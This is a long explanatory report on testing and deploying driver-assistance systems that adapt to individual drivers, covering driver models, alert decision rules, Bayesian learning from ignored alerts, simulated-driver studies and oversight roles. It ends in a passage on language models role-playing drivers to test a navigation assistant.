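# Testing and deploying driver assistance that adapts to the individual driver

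## What is an assistant that adapts to its driver, and who oversees it?

Driver-assistance systems warn the driver or help control the car's speed and steering, while the driver stays responsible for the car. Most behave the same way for every driver. An adaptive assistant changes its behaviour based on what it has learned about the driver, such as how they brake and follow other cars, when their attention lapses, and which kinds of help they accept. Most published examples are research prototypes. Adaptive assistants are harder to test than fixed systems because their behaviour depends partly on who has been driving.

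### One merge, two drivers

In *Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks*, DeCastro, Gopinath and colleagues (2022) at the Toyota Research Institute simulated a car joining a busy three-lane highway. When the driver gets distracted, the car continues the driver's last action until the driver's attention returns. The simulation has four invented drivers, named after characters in *The Simpsons*. Two of them, Bart and Homer, are equally prone to distraction. Without an alert, each has a 20% chance of returning to the task at every time step, which lasts a fifth of a second. An alert that gets through changes that chance to min(1, α + η), where α is the unaided chance and η is the driver's willingness to be influenced by alerts. Homer's η is 1, so the alert brings his attention back at once. Bart's is 0.01, so his chance rises from 20% to 21%.

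So the same lapse calls for different help. An assistant with a good record of both men would only alert Homer. For Bart, it might slow the car and widen the gap ahead, since another beep would be almost useless. The simulated assistant is simpler and can only choose whether to issue an alert. For real drivers, DeCastro and colleagues contrast a teenage novice, who needs brief and repeated prompts, with an experienced driver who is impaired and needs more substantial help. They write that the lane-keeping and collision-warning systems of 2022 intervened in the same way for both.

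A fixed system treats Bart and Homer alike because its rule uses no information about either man. A typical rule, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), requires a distraction warning when a driver has looked down, towards the lap or the centre console, for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more. Every new car in the EU has had to carry such a warning system since July 2026, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. For cars that steer and control speed at the same time, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE), sets a limit of 5 seconds with the eyes off the road for every driver.

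These figures are maximums, so a manufacturer may warn sooner, and the European Commission explicitly allows warnings to vary with the driver's behaviour and with earlier events. According to a separate Commission document on distraction, glances away from the road appear to raise crash risk significantly once they pass two seconds. An adaptive assistant can adjust its warnings in the second or more between that point and the latest warning the law allows.

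### Assistance, Level 2 and the driver model

The usual classification of driving automation comes from SAE, an engineers' standards body, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 to 5. Level 0 includes warnings and momentary help such as automatic emergency braking. At Level 1, the car gives sustained help with either steering or speed. Level 2, officially "partial driving automation", helps with both at once, and the driver must supervise at all times. According to SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), a chart for general readers, the person in the seat is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals. The driver may turn to something else while the system is in charge only at Level 3 and above.

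An adaptive assistant can be anywhere from Level 0 to Level 2, and learning about its driver doesn't raise its level. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) argues that for assistants that reason and converse, the operating arrangement determines who drives and who acts as the fallback, however flexible the software is.

In this report, an assistant is adaptive if it estimates the driver's preferences from observed behaviour and adjusts to them. Ordinary adaptive cruise control doesn't qualify, because it adapts to the car in front and holds a time gap that the driver picks from a few presets. Hasenjäger, Heckmann and Wersing (2020), in *A Survey of Personalization for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, call picking a setting explicit personalisation and estimating preferences from behaviour implicit personalisation. Explicit personalisation gives drivers a feeling of control, but it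 requires their attention and limits them to settings they can understand. Implicit personalisation takes no effort from drivers and allows much finer adjustment, but they may not know how their own assistant is configured.

To do this, the assistant needs a driver model, an internal estimate of how the driver behaves, what state they are in and how they respond to help. A driver model alone does not make a system adaptive. Hasenjäger and colleagues found that most driver models represented an average driver with fixed parameters, and *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), a paper on how cars should ask drivers to take over, makes the same criticism five years later.

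### Three kinds of help

Alerts and advice leave all of the driving to the driver, but their threshold, timing and frequency can adapt. To reduce false alarms, one lane-departure system in the survey by Hasenjäger and colleagues predicts whether the individual driver is about to correct the drift unaided. An assistant can err by warning unnecessarily or by failing to warn when it should. Failing to warn is the worse error, and an assistant that learns mainly from drivers' annoyance will come to make it more often.

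When an assistant shares control of speed or steering, its mistakes affect how the car moves. Controllability then matters, meaning the likelihood that the driver can avoid harm when the system does something hazardous. The driver can override the assistant using the pedals, steering wheel or settings. UNECE limits the steering force needed for an override to 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram weight. Overrides can also serve as training data for an adaptive assistant. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) describes a speed-control function that treats each override as a sign that its planned speed was wrong for this driver, and shifts its speed profile for that route towards what the driver did. But drivers press the accelerator for many reasons, and Hasenjäger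 and colleagues point out that shared control makes it hard to tell a deliberate correction from ordinary driving.

Spoken conversation is the least settled of the three. Early versions answered when asked. In one simulator study in the same survey, a voice acted as an attentive co-driver while people turned left into a major road, and most of them preferred it to information on a head-up display. A later version estimated which gaps in traffic each driver would accept. Newer assistants built on language models can also ask questions, but Feng shows that a driver's answer may establish little. In Feng's example, a car nearing roadworks asks its driver to pause a film and look ahead, and the driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The reply could mean that the driver is ready, is confident in the car, or is merely willing to cooperate. The example assumes Level 3, where the film is allowed.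 A Level 2 driver should already have been watching the road, but the reply would be just as ambiguous, and the exchange would take attention the driver needs for the roadworks.

### Who is the human in the loop?

"Human in the loop" means that a person can watch, correct or stop the system. Writers on driving often apply the phrase only to the driver, and they give the driver different roles. In *RESPOND* (2025), which describes a driving system built on a language model, the driver teaches the system. The system proposes an action such as keeping its lane, the driver answers with a preferred one such as accelerating, and the software stores the preference for similar low-risk situations. *Survey on Human-Vehicle Interactions and AI Collaboration for Optimal Decision-Making* (Muzahid, Zhao and Wang, 2024) uses the phrase mainly for drivers who share control with the automation. A driver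 can teach the system or share control with it and still be a poor safeguard against a sudden fault.

In *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2019) give more exact terms, which researchers and carmakers from Europe, North America and Japan worked out together. A driver who physically controls the car and monitors the situation is in the loop. A driver who only monitors is on the loop, and one who has stopped monitoring is out of the loop, even with both hands on the wheel. A Level 2 driver is supposed to be at least on the loop. Merat and colleagues treat these states as points on a continuum, however, and a driver who can feel the assistant's steering through the wheel is partly in the loop.

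Other people oversee the assistant too, most of them from outside the car.

| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| The driver | The road, the car's movements, its messages; rarely the driver model | The assistant in this car, at any moment |
| Test drivers and experimenters | The participant, the traffic and, with the right equipment, the assistant's live estimates | The manoeuvre or the session |
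| Ethics reviewers | The written plan: risks, consent, use of personal data | The study, before it starts or after a reported problem |
| Engineers who release software | Test results, software versions, whatever data customers' cars send back | A release, or a fault across the whole fleet through a later update |
| The approval authority | The maker's documents, tests on a representative vehicle, reports of serious crashes and yearly figures | Sale of the vehicle type, by refusing or withdrawing approval |

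The people further down the table have wider reach but act more slowly. An authority can take a model off the market, but it learns of a crash only afterwards. Ethics reviewers may never see the car move. During the merge, only the person at the wheel, or a test driver if one is aboard, can act in time. An ordinary customer knows less about what the assistant has learned than anyone with access to its data. If Bart's assistant stops alerting him because it predicts that he won't respond, he may notice only that the car is quieter. Saying that a system "keeps a human in the loop" therefore explains little about its oversight without specifying who that human is and what they can stop.

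### What adaptation does to testing

Developers usually start by running the software on logged drives and comparing its output with what the driver did. They then test it with simulated drivers, which are programs that stand in for people. Next, real people try the assistant in a driving simulator, on a closed track and on public roads under supervision. Developers then release it to some customers before general sale. Hasenjäger and colleagues describe a shorter sequence of playback, simulation and field test. Of the personalised assistance systems they reviewed in 2020, only one had reached a working prototype in real traffic.

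A tester can examine one car with a fixed system and expect the next to behave the same way. Approval practice relies on this. UNECE asks the manufacturer to submit a vehicle representative of its type, and the European Commission requires at least one test driver for spot checks of distraction warnings, by default somebody without glasses, a hat or a beard. But if two people buy identical adaptive cars, a month later the cars can respond differently to the same glance, and neither may match the one the authority drove. UNECE defines a vehicle type by its system characteristics and design, and the definition does not mention learned settings. Testers also cannot try every version. The four drivers in DeCastro and colleagues' work come from combining two traits with two values each. Ten such traits would give 1,024 drivers, even before varying the traffic. Testers can instead look for bounds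 that hold whatever the assistant learns, and concentrate on the extremes.

A fixed warning can be tested by checking whether it comes within 3.5 seconds, but it can be unclear what an adaptive assistant must do to pass, even for one driver. Matching the driver's own style is the obvious measure, but a doubtful one. Hasenjäger and colleagues cite a study in which both assertive and defensive drivers preferred a defensive style when the car seemed to drive itself, and simulator work in which people over 65 found their own style less comfortable than others. Those studies concerned automated driving, so their findings may not fully apply to Level 2. They suggest, however, that an assistant could copy its driver faithfully and still disappoint. Whether the driver's habits are safe is a separate question.

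The assistant also changes with use. One car-following controller in the survey updates its model whenever the driver follows another car manually, and gives older observations less weight. A test result therefore describes such a system as it was on the day of the test. Feng adds that habits change, stored preferences become outdated, and software updates change what the car can do, so a profile that predicted well on familiar trips may mislead both the driver and the assistant after an update.

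The driver also responds to the assistant. Suppose alerts stop Homer's lapses in attention. After some weeks, his record shows an attentive driver. If the assistant treats this as his character and cuts back the alerts, the lapses return, because the data only described Homer with alerts. In Feng's terms, the vehicle helps to produce the behaviour it observes. Trust also changes over a longer period, and UNECE warns that the better a system works, the less drivers are likely to supervise it. A short trial with new, watchful participants could miss this change. Fixed systems change their drivers too, but their rules stay the same while someone measures the effect.

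This makes ordinary comparisons unreliable. If an assistant has learned to send alerts mostly to drivers who respond to them, drivers who get many alerts will seem to benefit, but some of that apparent benefit will come from how they were selected. Feng proposes recording the rule that selected each prompt, including when it selected no prompt, and randomising the prompts in a simulator where that is suitable. Researchers should also test the driver model on new people and, separately, under a new rule for giving help. A model might make good predictions for new drivers as long as the alerts follow the old pattern, but fail once the assistant starts to act on those predictions.

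## How does the assistant model one driver and decide when to help?

A driver model estimates characteristics that change at different speeds. Distraction can come and go within seconds, while caution or a tendency to get distracted may last for years. Preferences about help fall somewhere in between, since people get used to an assistant or grow tired of it. The assistant can't observe any of this directly, so it infers it from pedal use, steering, gaze, overrides and, in newer cars, speech.

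### What the signals reveal

The same signal often fits more than one explanation. A driver who brakes late and hard may have been looking at a phone, or may always brake that way. Comparing the event with the person's earlier driving helps, but most ordinary trips reveal little about the driver. DeCastro and colleagues therefore average over several stretches of driving by the same person before they estimate a trait.

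Drowsiness warnings have used individual profiles since at least 2009, when Mercedes-Benz introduced Attention Assist. According to *International Coffee Day*, the company's press release for the system's tenth anniversary, Attention Assist builds a profile of the driver in the first few minutes of each trip and compares later driving with it, using more than 70 parameters. In tests with almost 700 drivers, the company found steering especially informative, because tired people make small errors and correct them in a characteristic way. The method could work poorly if a driver sets off exhausted, because the system would compare later driving with a profile of an exhausted driver.

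Steering also provides less information about the driver once the car does much of the steering. A camera avoids this problem. Mercedes-Benz Trucks' *Identify hazards, before they occur* describes the version for the Econic truck, which builds its profile mainly from head and pupil position. But a camera shows where the eyes point, and a driver can stare at the road while thinking about something else. Researchers have tried to measure mental effort more directly, with electrodes on the scalp. *Your Interface, Your Control* explains that theta brain activity tends to strengthen and alpha activity to weaken as a task gets harder. Such measurements are hard to replicate and depend heavily on interpretation, and few commuters would wear the electrodes.

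### Fitting a formula to one driver

The simplest method takes a standard formula for driving and fits its parameters to one person. A common choice is the intelligent driver model, which DeCastro and colleagues used for the traffic around their simulated drivers. It gives a car's acceleration as

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the car's speed, s is the gap to the car in front, and Δv is how fast that gap is closing. The other letters are the driver's desired speed v₀, preferred time gap T, gap when stationary s₀, maximum acceleration a and comfortable braking b. Software searches for the driver's values that best reproduce the recorded speeds and gaps. In steady traffic at 72 km/h, well below the desired speed, a driver with an s₀ of 2 metres keeps a gap of roughly 22 metres if T is 1 second and roughly 42 metres if T is 2 seconds.

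Judging by the makers' descriptions, the learning cruise control in some Hyundai and Kia cars is fairly close to this method. Hyundai, which announced the technology in 2019, says it learns the driver's following distance, acceleration and responsiveness, and takes speed and driving conditions into account. Kia's owner's manual lists the same three quantities under *Based on driving style*, a setting that also lets the driver adjust the style by hand. The system learns only while the driver is driving. Another edition of Kia's manual warns that the car may behave differently even when the displayed levels are the same, so the screen doesn't fully show what the car has learned.

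### Working backwards from choices to trade-offs

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for the trade-offs that would explain what a driver did. It assumes that each possible manoeuvre has a reward for the driver, calculated as a weighted sum of features such as time saved, closeness to other cars and harsh acceleration:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

The model uses the same features for every driver but gives them different weights. In the usual version, the probability of a manoeuvre is proportional to exp(R), so drivers usually choose high-reward manoeuvres but sometimes choose others. The software starts with a guess at the weights and predicts how the person will drive. It then adjusts the weights until the average features of the predicted driving match those of the person's real driving.

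Suppose a driver behind a lorry can stay there, for a reward of 0, or overtake. Overtaking saves 6 seconds but leaves a gap half a second shorter than is comfortable. With weights of 0.2 per second saved and −2 per second of missing gap, overtaking has a reward of 1.2 − 1.0 = 0.2, and the driver overtakes 55% of the time. Weights of 0.5 and −5.6 also give 0.2, so however many of these overtakes the assistant records, it can't tell a patient driver who tolerates small gaps from an impatient one who strongly dislikes them. But if a full second of gap is missing, the patient driver still overtakes 31% of the time and the impatient one only 7%. The assistant therefore needs to observe the driver in varied situations before it can rely on the weights.

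### Compressing a driver into a few numbers

Both methods need engineers to choose the parameters or features in advance. A neural network can instead learn a compact description of a driver. The network of DeCastro and colleagues describes a driver with two numbers, averaging over eight 20-second stretches of simulated driving. When labels are available, training moves the descriptions of drivers with the same label closer together and those of drivers with different labels further apart.

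Recent work on self-driving cars uses the same idea. *Drive My Way* (2026) turns a driver's profile into a string of numbers that conditions a vision-language-action model, a network that produces driving actions from images and text. Further training rewards the network for acting like that driver. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces style to a single value for aggressiveness, which the user can change. One value on a known scale is easier to check than two numbers that a network has learned, because an engineer may not know whether the learned numbers describe caution or only the roads that the person usually takes.

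### Learning from overrides

In *Learning from Shared-Control Overrides*, Xu, Adouane and colleagues (2026) used one driver's cruise-control overrides to predict how strongly that driver would want to accelerate when overtaking. The driver, an experienced commuter, drove a Renault Austral along a French highway three times. On the first trip the driver was not allowed to override the cruise control, on the second the cruise control was off, and on the third the driver could press the accelerator whenever the car seemed too slow.

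The researchers grouped 140 overtakes into three acceleration patterns to avoid a problem with predicting acceleration in a single step, which tends to average a driver's gentle and forceful overtakes into something the driver never does. They trained software to choose a pattern based on the conditions just before each overtake, and it chose the right one 89% of the time. A neural network then adjusted the chosen pattern to the situation. The driver mostly overrode the assistance when close behind a slower vehicle and well below the desired speed.

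This is promising for one driver, but it only tests prediction. The car did not carry out the predicted accelerations, and the researchers have only started a simulator study in which the software's output affects what happens next. They also left out overtakes where the driver accepted what the cruise control did, because only pedal use showed directly what the driver wanted. The software therefore had no examples of the cruise control being good enough.

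### Remembering what the driver says

The assistant can learn from a driver's speech why they are driving a certain way, which pedal data alone doesn't show. For example, "I'm late today" explains a burst of speed without implying a lasting preference. In *RESPOND*, the software stores each preference with a small grid of the risks around the car, and gives that preference priority only when the overall risk value is below 0.75.

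Production cars now have voice assistants with memory, but the memory is used more for errands than for driving. Rivian's assistant saves what it learns in each driver's profile, and the driver can switch the memory off. Rivian's examples include checking a calendar and finding a coffee stop. General Motors announced in July 2026 that it would launch an assistant later that year with a better understanding of driving habits, according to CBT News' *GM to develop AI assistant to deliver deeper vehicle integration*.

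Drivers can also teach an assistant by rating it. In *ProVoice* (2026), Susak, Liu and colleagues had 19 people repeat a virtual-reality drive while software varied how much a voice assistant did unasked, the volume of its alerts and two visual cues. After each drive, the software used the person's ratings to choose the assistant's next settings. Participants came to find the assistant more useful, more predictable and less mentally demanding, though practice may explain some of the improvement because they repeated the same scenario.

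### Do drivers want a copy of their own driving?

Many of these systems are designed to imitate the driver's own style. Hyundai says its cruise control drives "in an identical pattern as that of the driver", and Liu and colleagues assume that people want an automated car to drive much as they do.

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 15 students, who drove in a simulator and later returned as passengers in a simulated self-driving car. As passengers, they experienced an aggressive style, a defensive style, another participant's style and, without knowing it, their own. They preferred driving that was significantly more defensive than their own. They also tended to choose the style they thought was theirs (a correlation of 0.86), but they were bad at recognising their own style, with a correlation of only 0.40 between the style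 they thought was theirs and their real one.

The study doesn't support making every assistant a little more cautious than its driver, either. In one lane-changing task, several participants had left more room than the defensive car did. Yet one of them, who later experienced the defensive driving as a passenger, said it left "more than I would have probably".

In most later studies, people didn't want an exact copy of their own driving. In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Shah, Weber and Luedtke found that 14 simulator participants chose automated driving that was slower and smoother than their own, with larger gaps. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a study of lane positioning, most participants preferred a passive style that adapted to traffic. The most relevant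 study for driver assistance is *From Manual to Automated Driving* (2025), by Saljoqi, Orsini and colleagues, because it concerned adaptive cruise control. Its 28 participants generally wanted a larger gap with cruise control than they kept when driving themselves, although this depended on their driving style.

However, Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, report that earlier research found that imitating the driver's style improves comfort and other parts of the experience. Some of the disagreement may come from what "own style" means, because a person can like a style that feels familiar without driving that way. Most of the studies on both sides are about self-driving cars, and the simulator samples are small.

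Copying the driver looks like a mistake, at least for following distance. A cruise control that learns only from manual driving, as Kia's does, will probably follow more closely than many drivers want, unless the maker corrects for the difference or the driver changes the setting. One solution, proposed for self-driving cars in *MAVERIC* (2023), is to learn the person's style and then make it more or less aggressive. Learning from overrides, as Schwager and colleagues do, also helps because the driver is reacting to the assistant's driving.

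### When is an alert worth giving?

For alerts, the assistant has to weigh a possible benefit against the annoyance. A simple rule is to alert when

p × h × H > C.

Here p is the probability that the driver is distracted, h is the chance that a distracted driver heeds the alert, H is the harm avoided if they do, and C is the harm the alert does by annoying the driver. H and C must be in the same units. C should also include the attention the alert takes up and the risk that an irritated driver switches the system off.

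Suppose the harm avoided is worth 15 times the annoyance. Under the rule, the assistant alerts a driver who heeds 80% of alerts once the probability of distraction passes about 8%, but waits until 33% for a driver who heeds 20%. So the less responsive driver gets fewer warnings, even if both are equally distracted.

The values also change with the driving situation. A lapse matters more when the car in front is braking. How much an interruption annoys the driver varies too. Susak and colleagues describe an earlier study in which drivers were more stressed and less available to talk before junctions and roundabouts than when cruising in light traffic. The assistant can hold a question about the route until after the roundabout, but it should warn about a cyclist immediately.

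The designer still has to choose H and C, and that choice can determine which drivers get help. In the simulation by DeCastro and colleagues, the assistant earns 30 points when an alert brings back a distracted driver's attention and 10 for staying silent when the driver is attentive. It loses no points when a distracted driver ignores an alert, so trying again carries no direct penalty. If the designer subtracts points for every ignored alert, the assistant will give fewer alerts.

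### Three ignored alerts

An assistant usually has to learn h from the driver's responses. Suppose half of drivers are receptive and heed 80% of alerts, while the other half are unreceptive and heed 20%. A new driver ignores three alerts in a row. A receptive driver would do this with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, and an unreceptive driver with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this driver is receptive is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.512), or about 1.5%.

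The table shows what happens if the probability of distraction is 30% each time and the harm avoided is again worth 15 times the annoyance.

| Alerts ignored | Chance that the driver is receptive | Chance of heeding the next alert | Expected benefit, if annoyance costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2.25 |
| 1 | 20% | 32% | 1.44 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 24% | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 21% | 0.94 |

After the driver ignores a third alert, the expected benefit of another is less than the downside, and the assistant stops alerting. It then gets no more responses to learn from, so it may stay silent at this level of risk even if its model of the driver was wrong.

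It may well have been wrong, because the calculation assumes that the driver was distracted all three times. If the probability of distraction was 30%, about seven in ten of these alerts would go to a driver who was already paying attention. An attentive driver has nothing to correct, so the assistant records no response. If all three alerts were false, they are not evidence of how the driver treats real ones, and the chance that the driver is receptive should still be 50%.

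The assistant usually won't know which alerts were false, but it can account for the chance that some were. If seven in ten alerts are false, a receptive driver fails to respond to 76% of all alerts (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) and an unreceptive driver to 94%. After three ignored alerts, the chance that the driver is receptive is about 35%, far above 1.5%. The expected benefit of another alert is about 1.8, so the assistant should keep warning.

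A more dangerous possibility is that the driver is too drowsy or too absorbed in a phone to notice the alerts. The missing responses then suggest that the driver is in trouble now, and an assistant that treats them as a sign of a lasting dislike of alerts will withdraw its help when the driver most needs it. In a new EU car, the mandatory distraction warning would still sound, but the earlier, adaptive one would not.

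For a driver like Bart, who really does ignore most alerts, the assistant can compare p × h × H − C for a chime, a stronger warning and a reduction in speed, each with its own values of h and C.

### When the model cannot describe the driver

More data does not fix the mistake about false alerts. If only 30% of a car's alerts are real, a driver who heeds 80% of the real ones and ignores the rest will respond to about 24 out of 100 alerts. Given that count, a model that allows only for drivers who heed 80% or 20% of all alerts will assign nearly all the probability to the unreceptive type, even though this driver heeds most real alerts.

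Statisticians call this misspecification. None of the model's settings describes the real driver, so the software picks the closest fit, and more data of the same kind only increases its confidence in that setting.

The same can happen with the usual assumption about how people choose. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compares two models of a driver approaching a yellow light. The noisy-rational model gives each action a probability proportional to exp(θR), where R is the expected reward and θ is how consistently the person picks the better action. This is essentially the choice rule from inverse reinforcement learning. If θ is 0, the person chooses at random, so with two options the model can never give the worse one a probability above 50%.

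The risk-aware model, which comes from behavioural economics, allows for people who misjudge risks. It changes how large gains and losses seem, and it changes the probabilities too. For losses, it replaces a probability p with

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ).

With δ = 0.69, for example, a driver treats a 5% chance as if it were about 11%. Suppose stopping at the light means a guaranteed $40 late fee, while accelerating carries a 5% risk of a $500 ticket. The expected cost of accelerating is $25, so a rational driver accelerates. A driver who treats the 5% risk as 11% puts that cost at about $55 and stops.

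Kwon and colleagues gave 30 people a similar choice in an online survey. Participants imagined returning a rental car, with a penalty for being late and a $500 ticket for running the red light. Most chose to stop, even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red and accelerating was the better choice on average. When the chance was 95%, and stopping was sensible, both models predicted the choices about equally well. At 5%, the risk-aware model was much more accurate, because the noisy-rational model could not represent a majority making the worse choice.

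The participants answered questions rather than drove, and the survey modelled another road user, not the driver of the assisted car. The risk-aware model also has more parameters, so it needs enough data to avoid fitting noise, and Kwon and colleagues had to supply the rewards and probabilities themselves. Still, they found that the difference between the models could affect behaviour as well as predictions. In a second experiment, ten people stacked cups with a robot arm, and most chose a safe tower over a riskier one with a higher expected score. When the robot used the noisy-rational model, it often reached for the cup the person wanted.

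An adaptive assistant could make a similar mistake about its own driver. If the driver often stops at yellow lights because they overestimate the chance of a ticket, a noisy-rational model has to attribute the stops to something else, perhaps a very low weight on saving time. The assistant might then drive slowly on an open road, even though the driver has no ticket to worry about there and wants to get home.

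## What can tests on simulated drivers show?

A simulated driver can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone. Its programmer also knows exactly how distractible it is, which nobody knows about a real person, so an assistant's estimate is easy to check. But a simulated driver responds to help however its programmer chose, and the simulation can't show whether real drivers would respond that way. The highway merge with Bart and Homer, from the 2022 study by DeCastro and colleagues, is an early example with numbers simple enough to check by hand.

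### Four drivers and their alerts

The study has two more drivers, Lisa and Marge, who are rarely distracted. Marge and Homer are cautious and respond fully to alerts, while Lisa and Bart are confident and mostly ignore them. The software makes cautious drivers perceive the surrounding cars as enlarged by a factor of nine instead of three, so they leave more room.

Each simulated driver is either attentive or distracted. At each time step, an attentive driver becomes distracted with probability β and a distracted driver recovers with probability α. For Bart and Homer, β is 0.8 and α is 0.2. For Lisa and Marge, β is 0.2 and α is 0.8. An alert works only if the driver accepts it. It then raises α and lowers β by the alert effect η, within the limits of 0 and 1, for a fixed number of time steps. The value of η is 1 for Homer and Marge and 0.01 for Bart and Lisa.

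DeCastro and colleagues first trained software to drive as each of the four simulated drivers, rewarding speed and penalizing crashes. They then trained a separate alert policy for each driver, a rule that decides at every time step whether to alert. For comparison, they trained another alert policy on an average driver, with α and β both at 0.5 and η at 0.505, and tested it on all four drivers. They also ran the drivers with no alerts.

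### What the scores show

A driver loses 10 points for each time step spent distracted, so scores closer to zero are better.

| Driver | Own alert policy | Average-driver policy | No alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisa | −85 | −181 | −192 |
| Marge | −80 | −45 | −176 |
| Bart | −123 | −744 | −745 |
| Homer | −117 | −162 | −770 |
| Mean | −101.2 | −283.0 | −470.8 |

On average, the personalised alerts left drivers distracted for just over a third as long as alerts from a policy trained on the average driver did. Only Marge was more attentive under the average-driver policy than under her own, and DeCastro and colleagues point out that the average driver is more distractible than she is. That policy also slowed her down, with a speed score of 421 against 446 under her own. Homer's speed score under the average-driver policy was 391, worse than the 404 he got with no alerts.

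Summed over the four drivers, personalised alerts beat average ones by 727 points. Bart accounts for 621 of those points, and his result is hard to reconcile with the equations. Without alerts he loses 745 points for about 75 distracted time steps. If he is distracted 80% of the time, a drive lasts about 93 steps. With an η of 0.01, even constant alerts could only reduce his distraction to 79%, for a score of around −735. The published −123 would mean that he was distracted about 13% of the time. A shorter drive can't explain the difference, because he earned 444 points for speed at no more than 5 per step, which takes at least 89 steps. Lisa's −85 is also hard to reconcile with the equations, which give her a score near −180.

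Something beyond the published equations must therefore have affected these two scores. Only Marge's and Homer's alerts could have worked as described, and personalising them improved Homer's score by 45 points but worsened Marge's by 35. So the large average advantage is weak evidence for personalisation, even within the simulation.

The test also left out the mistake an adaptive assistant is most likely to make, which is confusing one type of driver with another. The study tested each personalised policy only with the driver it was trained for, so it doesn't show what happens when the assistant mistakes Bart for Homer. Its results suggest that such mistakes are likely. The average statistical separation between driver types was 4,940 when a fifth of the training data was labelled with the driver's identity, and 435 when none was. Data from real drivers doesn't come with these labels, although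 DeCastro and colleagues suggest asking some drivers about their preferences.

### The number no driver supplied

In the long run, a driver in this model is distracted for a share β / (α + β) of the time, which for Homer without alerts is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If he accepts alerts often enough to keep them in effect, the share falls to zero when η is 1, because his chance of becoming distracted is then zero, but only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3), or 70%, when η is 0.1. The same alert can therefore eliminate distraction or barely reduce it, depending on the value of η, which DeCastro and colleagues chose without data from real drivers.

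They also assumed that cautious drivers welcome help, and tied η to caution. The simulation therefore leaves out cautious drivers who resent being told what to do and reckless drivers who are glad of a warning. η also doesn't fall as alerts repeat, so the hundredth alert works as well as the first. Real drivers may differ. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), a study of how people respond to an automated car's suggestions, one participant said that continuous beeping left them indifferent to the help.

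DeCastro and colleagues checked the simulated drivers in an online survey. The 500 participants watched short examples and rated how safe, distracted or risky the driving looked, or how similar it was to their own. Their answers broadly matched what the researchers had intended. This supports the claim that Bart looks distracted, but it provides no evidence about η, because participants judged somebody else's driving and received no alerts.

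### What the Toyota group has since tried on people

Two years later, some of the same researchers tested warnings on real drivers. *Personalizing driver safety interfaces via driver cognitive factors inference* (Sumner, DeCastro and colleagues, 2024) analyses data from 27 people who drove in a moving simulator, where traffic lights turned yellow as they approached. The warning was either a yellow circle or a set of stripes across the road. When it appeared, less impulsive drivers tended to slow down and more impulsive drivers tended to speed up.

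The simulated drivers from 2022 could not have shown that a warning can backfire. Their η lies between 0 and 1, so at worst an alert has no effect. The two studies measured different things, attention in one and speed in the other, but a developer who had tested only on Bart and Homer would have had no reason to look for this effect.

Personalisation also helped less in Sumner and colleagues' study than in the 2022 simulation, where it provided about half of the improvement in distraction. Drivers averaged 17.36 m/s at yellow lights without warnings and 15.48 m/s when they always got one. The researchers estimated an average of 15.10 m/s if their software had chosen when to warn, so personalisation provided about a sixth of the total reduction. That estimate is uncertain because the software made its choices afterwards, from recorded drives, and picked the better option for the driver only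 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Most of the group's later work has been about racing. In *Dreaming to Assist*, DeCastro, Silva and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that estimates whether the driver wants to overtake or stay behind, then adjusts the steering and pedals to help. They tested it only on simulated drivers and list a trial with people as future work. Coaching software has already been tested with people. In *Computational Teaching for Driving via Multi-Task Imitation Learning* (2024), seven people practised in a simulator with a software coach and eight without. In *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching*, Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2025) used 50 people's responses to assistance to choose which racing skill each should practise first. They report better lap times and smoother driving.

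*Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tried the same idea on simulated learners and then on people. It used shared control that steers learners towards situations where they have most to learn. In a simple computer game about landing a spacecraft, simulated learners who trained with this help later landed better on their own than those who trained without any help.

The new form of help had mixed results in a test with 30 people on a simulated racetrack, ten for each training method. People who practised alone improved their lap times significantly more than the helped group. The helped group became smoother and closer to an expert's driving, and had fewer than half as many collisions during practice. In a parallel-parking task with another 30 people, the helped group improved more than those who practised alone, mainly when they started from an unfamiliar angle.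 The tests on simulated learners gave no sign that unaided practice might work better for the skill participants were trying to improve, although the comparison is loose because those learners were landing a spacecraft, not driving. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that people practising alone fixated on lap time and neglected the rest, which a simulated learner trained on a fixed score cannot do.

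### When a language model plays the driver

Developers can test a voice assistant by having a language model play the driver. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested an in-car navigation assistant on 50 personas, which are written descriptions of invented people. Each persona had four versions. Two wanted the fastest route and two wanted to avoid tolls, and in each pair one volunteered the preference while the other waited for the assistant to ask. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each played every version of every persona.

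In one task, the driver cancelled a stop and the first attempt to update the route failed. The assistant respected the driver's preference 18 to 44 percentage points more often when the driver had volunteered it, whichever model played the driver. In the other task, the driver added a breakfast stop under a tighter deadline. For drivers avoiding tolls, volunteering the preference raised how often the assistant respected it by 4 points when GPT played the driver and by 14 with Gemini, but lowered it by 36 with Claude.

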